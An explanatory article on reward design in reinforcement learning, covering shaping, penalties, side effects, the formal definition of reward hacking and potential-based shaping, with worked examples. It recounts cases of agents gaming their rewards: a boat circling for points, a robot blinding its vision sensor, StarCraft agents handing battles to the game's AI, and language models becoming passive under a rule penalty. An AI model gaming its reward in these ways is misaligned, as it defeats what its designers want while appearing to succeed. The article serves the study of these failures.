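# How added reward terms cause side effects and hide faults in reinforcement learning

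## What a reward function does and why designers add terms to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and driving software, and to adjust the behaviour of language models that have already learned to predict text. Designers tend to add terms to a reward function over time. They start with a reward for success, then add a bonus to help the program learn and a penalty for unwanted behaviour they have seen, and each added term changes which behaviour earns reward.

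### One robot and its reward

For a robot that carries coffee from an office kitchen to people's desks, the *agent* is the program that controls the robot. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, which includes the robot's position, the battery level and whether there is a cup on the tray. The agent chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning, and one step later it gets a *reward* and a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state. Learning consists of changing the policy. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) counts the calculation of the reward as part of the agent's surroundings, even if it happens inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

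What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the total reward over an episode (here, one trip or one shift). Usually a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If a delivery earns 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a delivery on the fifth step adds 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 to the return, and one on the tenth step adds only 3.87. Discounting therefore rewards faster delivery. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a good deal of training, it is no better at escaping. The designer wanted it to escape quickly, but its return is 1 whether it heads straight for the exit or wanders for an hour first.

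Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is something a sensor or script can measure, each w is its *weight*, and each product is one *reward term*. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, adopt this form partly because people can read it, and point out that only the proportions between the weights matter. Doubling every weight doesn't change which behaviour is best.

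The *task metric* is a separate thing: the measure of what the designer is after, which in this office is the number of cups that arrive full. Shi and Knox note that people usually can't measure their real objectives directly, so the reward has to make do with stand-ins. Suppose the robot can detect that it has put down a cup but not how much coffee is left in it. Its designer pays 10 per cup and, to discourage spilling, subtracts w times the jerkiness of the ride. Here are three policies over one shift, with invented figures and no discounting:

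| Policy | Cups delivered | Cups delivered full | Total jerkiness | Return if w = 0 | Return if w = 1 | Return if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 6 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 30 | −240 |
| Gentle | 4 | 4 | 5 | 40 | 35 | −10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the jerkiness term, the robot learns to race and spills half the coffee. With a weight of 1 on that term, it learns to drive gently, but with a weight of 10 it learns to stay in the kitchen, because the penalty for any movement exceeds the reward for a delivery. Any weight between 0.8 and 8 would have worked. That range is fairly wide, but the designer can't determine it from the formula because it depends on how the robot drives.

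### Why another term

One reason designers add reward terms is to speed up learning. A robot that receives a reward of 10 only when it makes a delivery may roll about for thousands of steps before its first success, and until then no action looks better than any other. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a trade-off between sparse and dense rewards. Dense rewards give more feedback, which makes learning easier, but they are harder to specify accurately than sparse ones, such as a reward for capturing the king, and the errors show up as wrong behaviour. The coffee robot's designer might add a small reward for every metre it moves towards the desk. Reward that guides the agent towards a solution without itself measuring success is called *shaping*, and careless shaping can teach an agent to travel in loops.

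Designers also add terms because the job has requirements that the original reward left out. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, with a small deduction at every step for jerky motion. Their can-collecting robot loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. They suggest, too, that such a robot might get a negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. (One way to avoid being yelled at is to avoid people.)

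Designers also add terms as patches, after the agent does something silly. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) calls this kind of after-the-fact shaping "very common" and gives its own example, from a video game in which the player's character has to climb platforms to reach a joey. The added reward is given for moving left on even-numbered platforms, moving right on odd-numbered ones, and moving up. Designers revise rewards in autonomous driving too. All eight groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the driving looked satisfactory. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same cycle of training and refinement, and attributes many failed attempts partly to the need to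 balance conflicting signals.

The joey patch is a good example of an *over-engineered* reward. Its terms prescribe how to act instead of measuring an outcome, and they suit only one training setup. If the way up were moved to the other end of a platform, the bonus would reward the agent for walking away from it. Either defect alone makes a reward over-engineered, regardless of how many terms it has. A reward that measures six well-chosen outcomes may be perfectly sound.

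Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should convey "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may find a way to take them and lose the game. They would put knowledge about good methods elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy. Shi and Knox similarly object that shaping terms put people's beliefs about how to do a task into the reward. They suggest asking why each objective matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" matter because they save time, so the reward should include the duration of the trip. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic could earn a high reward by taking a two-hour detour through empty countryside.

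This is sound advice, but the line between what and how is not always clear. For a passenger, a smooth ride is an outcome, but for a cup of coffee it is only a way to avoid spilling. Shi and Knox themselves use peak acceleration or jerk as a measurable stand-in for "minimise collisions", and they allow designers to put shaping terms back in when the outcome terms alone give the agent too little to learn from.

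### Too few terms and too many

Leaving out added terms can also be risky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the best-known argument for including them, using the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to protect the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

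A small difference in return can be enough to cause a side effect. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering coffee to a desk, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step after the first. The direct route takes five steps and breaks a vase, while a detour takes six steps and avoids it. The direct route returns 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 and the detour returns 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Because the reward function has no term for the vase, the robot breaks it to gain 0.66.

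The broken vase is a *side effect*, an unwanted consequence of the behaviour that the reward encourages. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Social Impact*, give the more everyday example of a delivery robot that is rewarded only for speed and spills coffee on the carpet. They add that the robot shouldn't run over cats either, though outdoors it may have to run over ants. A designer therefore can't simply forbid all consequences. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them.

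A designer can easily protect the vase by subtracting 1 from the reward when the robot breaks it. The penalty falls on the third step, so it lowers the direct route's return by 0.81, to 5.75, which makes the route around the vase better. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list and penalise every such disruption.

They consider several general penalties that might cover every case, and each creates an incentive of its own. If the penalty grows with how far the room is from its initial state, the agent will resist every source of change, including what other people do in the room. Measuring change against what would have happened had the robot done nothing is better, but doing nothing can be drastic if the robot is holding a heavy box. A penalty on the agent's capacity to influence its environment could lead the robot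 to smash the vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

Reward designers face a dilemma because the agent can sacrifice anything the reward leaves out, but adding a term gives it something else to maximise, in ways that may have little to do with why the designer added it. Even so, when a measure can be gamed, Shi and Knox recommend adding further measures of the same objective, so that the only practical way to score well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wanted. Whether this works must depend on the measures failing in different ways.

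### Reward hacking, exactly

Amodei and colleagues treat *reward hacking* as a separate failure, in which the agent finds an easy way to earn reward that defeats the reward's purpose. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. Poole and Mackworth describe a delivery robot that avoids having undelivered mail by putting it all in the garbage. In both cases, the training reward goes up while the task metric goes down.

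Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Take two reward functions, the one used in training and the true one, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In words, moving from π to π′ improves the training return and worsens the true one.

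Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. Suppose the training reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns 1 in training and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is truly worth 2. The training reward ranks these two choices in the wrong order, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the training reward counts the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Omissions can therefore be harmless. Their rule of thumb is that the omitted details must together matter no more than any one of the details that the reward includes.

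That safety disappears once policies can choose actions with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The proof is short for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose a policy and then stick to it. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst one, and mixing these two by coin toss yields every level of return in between. If another policy had the same training return as a mix with 60% of the best policy, but the same true return as a 40% mix, then the 50% mix would have a lower training return than that policy and a higher true return, which would make the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so both rewards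 rank policies identically. Policies that choose afresh at every step need a more geometrical proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since derived the result as a special case of a theory that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

If a reward is exactly right, adding a term that changes how it ranks even two policies makes the new reward hackable with respect to the old one, however small the term's weight, unless the new reward is constant. Deleting such a term has the same effect, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer short rewards to long ones. Skalse and colleagues worry at least as much about short rewards, since a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values.

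But the theorem shows only that a badly ordered pair of policies exists, and training may never find it. The table of coffee deliveries has such a pair even at the good weight of 1. If the robot drives gently on four days out of five and stays parked on the fifth, its average return is 28, with 3.2 full cups a day. Brisk driving returns 30, with 3 full cups. The training reward therefore ranks brisk driving higher even though it delivers fewer full cups. This does no harm, because training leads to gentle driving every day, which beats both policies on return and on full cups. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition may be too strict. The definition also counts very good behaviour that earns little in training, which an agent may be unlikely to learn. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to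 solve climate change on the way. In experiments by Pan and colleagues that they cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five settings out of nine.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this definition as canonical but notes that it is strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as what happens when a training reward starts as a reasonable stand-in for the true reward, but optimising it leads to a low true reward. The second definition is closer to what a designer fears, but applying it requires a training run or a good forecast of one.

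A *concealed fault* is an error in the reward that tests and training scores do not show, and the coffee robot's reward already has one. With a penalty of 1 for driving through the vase, the robot goes round it, delivers on time and passes every test in the office where it learned. But suppose the robot moves to an office where the way round is three steps longer than the direct route instead of one. Going round now returns 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78, against 5.75 for driving through the vase, so a robot that maximises its return will drive through. The penalty was too small from the start, but the short detour in the first office hid this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) traces faults of this kind to the way people write rewards. They picture certain training scenarios and make sure that the reward produces the right behaviour in those, but in effect leave the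 right behaviour in other situations unspecified.

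## Adding hints to speed up learning

The more choices the coffee robot must get right in a row, the longer it takes to stumble on its first rewarded delivery. Suppose the route to the desk has 20 junctions, each with one correct and one wrong turn, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that turns at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. A failure at the last junction earns zero reward, the same as a failure at the first.

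Now suppose we add a reward of 1 for each correct turn, and the robot repeats any turn that earned a reward. On average it fails once at each junction before it finds the correct turn, so it reaches the desk on about its 21st attempt, which is a strong argument for shaping.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into the problem with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm could learn either half of the job (lifting the brick, or stacking a brick that was already in its gripper) from a reward for success alone. For the whole job, that kind of reward taught it nothing, because random movement practically never produces a grasp and then a stack. So the researchers added rewards for the stages on the way:

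| Reward at each step | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1 while the bricks are stacked | Nothing |
| The same, plus 0.25 for holding the brick up | To grasp, very slowly |
| The same, plus 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| The same, plus amounts that rise smoothly as the fingers approach the first brick and as the held brick approaches the second | The whole task |

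In the third row, the extra hint made the arm much quicker at the part of the task it covered but didn't help with the part after it, so the arm got stuck a little further along.

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how hints speed up learning. Their hint is a rough estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state. Like many exploration methods, their learning algorithm favours actions it has seldom tried, but it scales that preference by the hint and also uses the hint to cap its own estimates of future reward. If the cap for one action is below the value of another, the agent soon stops trying the first action and no longer visits states it could reach only through that action. The remaining states form the *effective state space*.

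They prove an upper bound on the agent's total shortfall, the return it misses by not playing perfectly from the start. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. This makes the practice needed to bring the average shortfall to a given level roughly proportional to the number of remaining states, so a hint that rules out half of a maze cuts that practice by about half.

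Their simulations fit this account. In one maze, the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left end, so the hint let it avoid exploring the right half, and it learned much faster. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with the start at one end and the goal at the other, where there was little to rule out. Gupta and colleagues also varied the quality of the hints by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor. Small distortions made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors, because the agent couldn't go around states with misleading estimates as it could on an open grid.

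These mazes are tiny, though, and the hints were derived from the right answer, so the simulations don't show how much a designer's own hint would help. The method also interferes less with learning than most shaping does, because the hint only steers exploration and its influence fades as the agent gains experience. Designers more often add the hint permanently to the reward, as in many published driving rewards.

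### A bicycle, a boat and a brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The learning algorithm was working correctly, since roughly half of each lap led towards the goal and earned reward, while the other half brought no penalty. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper that solved this problem, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's remark that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", their term for the reward.

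The most famous case of circling appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

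According to OpenAI, the boat was rewarded only for hitting targets, and finishing the race earned nothing by itself. DeepMind (2020) presents this as a shaping failure, in which a reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to circling. That description fits the targets' purpose, since the game's makers presumably put them there to draw players along the course. But the targets were not a hint added to a sound reward. If the bicycle's designers had deleted their hint, they would have had a correct reward that was hard to learn from, whereas deleting the boat's targets would have left no reward at all.

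The Lego arm failed in three more ways while Popov and colleagues were writing its hints. In one, the arm learned from the rewards for reaching and grasping to use a grip that made stacking impossible. In another, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it gained the stacking reward. In the third, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The grasping reward was for a brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, but the researchers had measured from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping the brick apparently raised that point high enough.

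Popov and colleagues caught all three problems because they could watch the arm. The problem with the bicycle was also easy to catch. A hint is more troublesome if it works in the training setup where the designer checks it but goes wrong in a different setup.

### When going in circles pays

The bicycle's fault fits into a corridor. The goal is five steps away and pays 10. As a hint, each step towards the goal pays 1 and each step away from it pays 0. Going straight to the goal returns

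1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴

and stepping forwards and back for ever returns

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 50.3 |

The hint works as intended at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 the robot earns a much higher return by never reaching the goal. Its best option at 0.99 is to walk four steps and then move back and forth just short of the goal, which returns 51.7. Avoiding the goal becomes more rewarding than reaching it at a discount factor of about 0.96.

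A designer who tests this reward with a discount factor of 0.9 finds a robot that learns quickly and goes straight to the goal. The fault is still there, and it appears when somebody raises the discount factor. For example, if the robot moves to a corridor 50 steps long, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the reward of 10 at the far end to 0.06, so the obvious response is to raise the discount factor. Whoever does this has no particular reason to suspect the reward function, because they haven't changed it.

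The robot can collect the same hint reward repeatedly, so raising the goal reward doesn't fix the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal reward would have to be about 49 to stop shuttling from being the better option, and with 0.999 it would have to be about 499.

### Hints that cancel out

The obvious remedy is to charge the robot for stepping away as well as paying it for stepping forwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact way to do this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher in states that seem nearer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the hint it receives is

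F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The hints, discounted like any other reward, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Everything in the middle cancels, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other, and the total is

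γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the first part disappears. In an episode that never ends, it shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the hints add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.99, the first step forwards gives a hint of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back gives 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. One round trip adds 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0995, and an endless series of them adds up to 0.0995/(1 − 0.99²), which is exactly 5. On the direct route, the five hints are 1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, which also add up to 5 after discounting. A robot that never moves receives 0.05 per step, and its discounted total is 5 as well.

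Every behaviour gets the same total of 5 from the hints, so only the goal reward makes a difference to the total return. Going straight to the goal returns 14.6 and shuttling returns 5. At γ = 0.9 the individual hints are different but still total 5, and the returns are 11.6 and 5. No discount factor below 1 makes the robot turn back.

The γ in the formula is easy to overlook, but without it the hints are no longer neutral. A plain difference of potentials gives +1 for a step forwards and −1 for a step back. Discounted at 0.99, these hints total 4.9 on the direct route and 0.5 for shuttling. This difference favours the right behaviour here, but in another environment it could favour the wrong one.

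Telescoping shows that the hints cancel along any one path. For environments that involve chance, Klassen sets out the original proof, which looks at one choice at a time. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Potential-based shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It subtracts the same amount for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. The amount is also the same for every policy, so a policy that fell slightly short of the best without hints falls short by just as much with them.

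Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards does not apply to potential-based shaping, because these hints change every policy's return from a given start by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. If Popov and colleagues had used the height of the wrong point on the Lego brick as a potential, the arm would have gained reward once for flipping the brick and lost it later, and stacking would have remained the best policy. Shaping would not help the boat, because once the rewards for its targets cancel out, it has nothing left to maximise.

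*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, adding potential-based hints is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other hint can produce a worse policy in some environment. It may still be harmless in a particular one, as the crude +1 for stepping forwards was in the corridor at 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes that leave the best policies unchanged for each particular task. But a designer has to know how the environment behaves to use this wider set, and someone who knew that in detail would have less need of hints.

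### What the guarantee leaves open

The cancellation depends on the potential being zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that otherwise the hints can make an agent prefer a worse outcome. An agent at a fork with potential 0 chooses between two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With hints, the total is 100 + 10γ for the first exit and 1000γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the second exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in practically all applications.

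To fix this, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero and still give the hint for entering it. Leaving out that hint doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the exits could have the same lopsided potentials. The rule also applies to time limits. If an episode is stopped after 150 steps, the agent's current state is the final one, so its potential must be zero for that episode, although it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

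This is easy to get wrong, partly because the correct version can look like a bug. Suppose the corridor's designer prefers positive numbers and sets the potential to 5 minus the distance, which gives 0 at the start and 4 one step from the goal. With the required zero at the goal, the hint for the final step is −4, which appears in the robot's log as a penalty for arriving. An engineer who removes that penalty breaks the cancellation. With one goal the damage may be slight, but with several exits it brings back the fork. Grześ finds a similar hazard when several agents learn together. In a two-player game, a large potential on a final state with a reward of −10 creates a new equilibrium, in which both players head for that state and neither gains by changing course alone.

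The theorem also covers only which policies are best. It does not cover how long a learner takes to find one, or how it will behave if training stops early. Suppose a desk is two metres away behind a glass wall, the way round is twenty metres, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the desk. The robot earns hints for driving up to the glass, then is penalised for every step of the detour that takes it further from the desk. The hints cancel over a complete trip, but the robot has to complete one to learn this, and until then the detour looks worse than it would with no hints.

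Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives what I'd call the most useful way to think about this.

Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q(s, a) estimates, which need starting values. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based hints makes exactly the same updates as a learner without hints whose starting estimates include the potential. The hints therefore act as a first guess. A good guess saves a lot of practice, while a bad one has to be unlearned, but the learner reaches the same answer either way if it trains for long enough.

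The ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent can get from it. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, without any other hint, this return is 7.29 at four steps from the goal and 6.56 at five. With these numbers as potentials, moving forwards from four steps away gives a reward of 0, and moving back gives 0.9 × 6.56 − 7.29 = −1.39. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, since the right move is always the one with an immediate reward of 0. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

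In practice, designers have to use a rough estimate. Klassen describes tests Ng and colleagues ran on a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to account for the random moves, and they also tried half that value. On a harder grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential rose with each flag collected. Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful hints. However, the distance to the goal is easy to count on a grid. Popov and colleagues point out that in the Lego task, a real robot would need extra equipment just to locate the bricks, and a hint based on distance needs those locations at every step.

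Perhaps for such reasons, designers rarely use potential-based shaping, the safe form. Gupta and colleagues report this and add that most applications rely on hand-made hints that may well change the best policy.

Designers can also use what they know about a task to choose where training attempts start, instead of adding it to the reward. Popov and colleagues started the arm's attempts at random points along a successful run, so that some began with the brick already in the air and nearly in place. A reward only for stacking was then enough. Every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, which 16 simulated robots can complete in less than an hour. Learning from the usual start with the full set of hints took up to ten times as many steps. But the successful runs came from a controller that they had already trained, so the method requires a person or a previously trained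 controller to solve the task first.

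## Adding penalties and bonuses for further requirements

A penalty for spilling coffee or wasting time is meant to change the best policy, whereas a well-made hint leaves it unchanged. If the designer made the spilling penalty cancel out over an episode, as potential-based hints do, the best policy would spill as much as before. The designer therefore can't rely on the guarantee for hints and has to work out what other behavior each new penalty or bonus makes worthwhile.

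### Crashing to save time

Designers often penalize an agent for every step so that it doesn't waste time. Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, −1 for a crash, which ends the episode, and 10 for a delivery. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

| Attempt | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the coffee | 60 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Runs out of time | 100 | −10 |
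| Crashes early | 5 | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |

Delivering comes first, as it should. But an early crash beats an honest failure, and a robot that is still learning fails a lot. If it delivers in a fraction p of its attempts and otherwise runs out of time, its average return from trying is

4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

This average is better than −1.5 only if p is above 8.5/14, or about 61%. A robot that succeeds half the time averages −3 by trying, so it would score higher by driving into the nearest wall.

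Early in training, the robot's success rate is far below 61%. Attempts that end in a crash earn more than most of the others, so the learning algorithm makes crashing more likely. The more often the robot crashes, the less it practises delivering, and its success rate may never reach the point where trying to deliver earns more than crashing. A designer who compares only finished policies will miss this, because the best policy is still to deliver. With a step penalty of 0.01, running out of time returns −1 and any crash returns less, so the robot never gains by crashing. The designer can also calculate in advance how large a crash penalty would achieve the same thing.

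Hao (2026) may have run into this problem in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, where a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the arm ended up colliding every time. Hao doesn't give the cause. The reward included a penalty for each step, so the arithmetic above is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it. In the main experiments, an episode ended only when the arm reached the target or had taken 100 steps.

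### Standing still to stay upright

With walking robots, designers usually worry about the opposite problem, that the robot will fall over and end the episode too soon. They often add a *survival bonus*, a reward for every time step on which the robot is still upright.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested each version without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. The walker trained with no bonus tended to fall forward, and the one trained with a bonus of 5 stood still.

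For example, suppose forward movement earns a reward of 4 per step and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. An agent early in training falls after 50 steps if it tries to walk, but it can stand still for all 200.

| Survival bonus per step | Beginner tries to walk | Beginner stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 250 | 200 |
| 5 | 450 | 1,000 |

A skilled walker that stays up for all 200 steps earns 800 more than a robot that stands still, whatever the bonus. The reward therefore ranks walking first in every row, just as the coffee robot's reward ranks delivery first. The large bonus fails because standing earns more reward until the robot can walk well, and a robot that only stands doesn't learn to walk. Without a bonus, a robot that falls loses only the reward for the distance it would have covered later. A beginner wouldn't have gone far, so it loses little by lunging forward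 and falling.

A survival bonus also depends on a rule for when the robot has fallen. Usually the episode ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine learning results, explains that this rule saves computing time and helps learning. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash about on the floor, incurring energy penalties that make the good steps look bad.

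In one anecdote, Batra and colleagues removed the rule for ending episodes from a simulated humanoid. They were looking for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The rule had been enforcing a requirement that the reward didn't include.

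### Doing nothing to save effort

When the penalty for jerky motion was too high, the coffee robot stayed parked in the kitchen. Any penalty for effort can have this result, because an agent can usually avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on simulated pedestrians, describes a less obvious case, in which standing still also uses energy. Walking at the most efficient speed uses energy twice as fast as standing. If the goal is ten seconds away, walking there uses as much energy as standing for 20 seconds. With a time limit of 15 seconds, a pedestrian trained to minimise energy use should therefore stay where it is. A limit above 20 seconds would solve the problem but make every training episode longer, so the paper proposes a final penalty for pedestrians that haven't arrived.

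*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains an agent to decide when to run a computationally demanding simulator, with a reward of −1 for each run. If the agent never runs the simulator, it gets the highest possible return, zero, and may never finish the task. A final penalty therefore lowers the return of every unfinished episode to one point below the worst return a finished episode can have. With a limit of 20 runs, a finished episode returns at least −20 and an unfinished one always returns −21. The agent still saves runs, but it can no longer get a higher return by leaving the task unfinished.

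Added penalties can also teach language models to do very little. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models to carry out system administration and customer service tasks while following rules that did not affect task success, such as not repeating a request that had just been refused. The training method runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When every attempt at a hard task fails, all of them get the same reward for success, so their rewards differ only in the penalty for breaking rules. Attempts in which the model does very little break few rules, so training reinforces them. When the penalty was the only reward term, task success fell to zero in every training run.

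The models rewarded for both success and rule-following broke almost no rules and still completed most of their tasks, whereas those rewarded only for success broke a rule in nearly every episode. But adding only a penalty to the success reward wasn't reliable. Li and Shi also had to reward the model for doing what a rule required, start training with a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, and phase out the extra terms once the model followed the rules. They advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.

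They also tried a penalty for destructive commands on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while the number of productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model hadn't become passive. Its success rate was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce harm. It is weaker evidence that the penalty costs nothing in task success, since a model that fails nine tasks out of ten has little success to lose. (Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for people.)

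### Bonuses that never run out

The boat that circled in a lagoon could collect the same targets repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues give two anecdotes in which reward terms that researchers wrote themselves had the same weakness.

Samvelyan and colleagues wanted agents to win small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, so they rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Against a race whose shields recharge, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot again instead of finishing the enemies off.

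Whidden added a novelty bonus to help an agent explore the game Pokémon Red. The program stored screens the agent had seen and paid a reward for any screen that didn't closely match one in the store. The agent soon found its way out of the starting room, but then it stayed near moving water, flowers and people walking about, because they kept producing slightly different screens that earned the reward. Whidden changed the threshold so that a screen had to differ more to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

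Rewarding the StarCraft agents only for winning can also go wrong. In another of the anecdotes, Foerster describes training them without the reward for damage. The agents learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and fought the battle for them. Their rewards went up, so the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing.

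Anecdotes like these can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is, because researchers remember the surprising runs and have little reason to write up a damage bonus that worked.

### A penalty for changing anything

All these terms cover requirements that somebody thought of in advance. A general penalty on side effects is supposed to protect the things nobody listed, but the designer has to define what counts as a change. Amodei and colleagues point out that this definition could depend on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan could be described as a constant feature of the room or as something that changes the room all the time.

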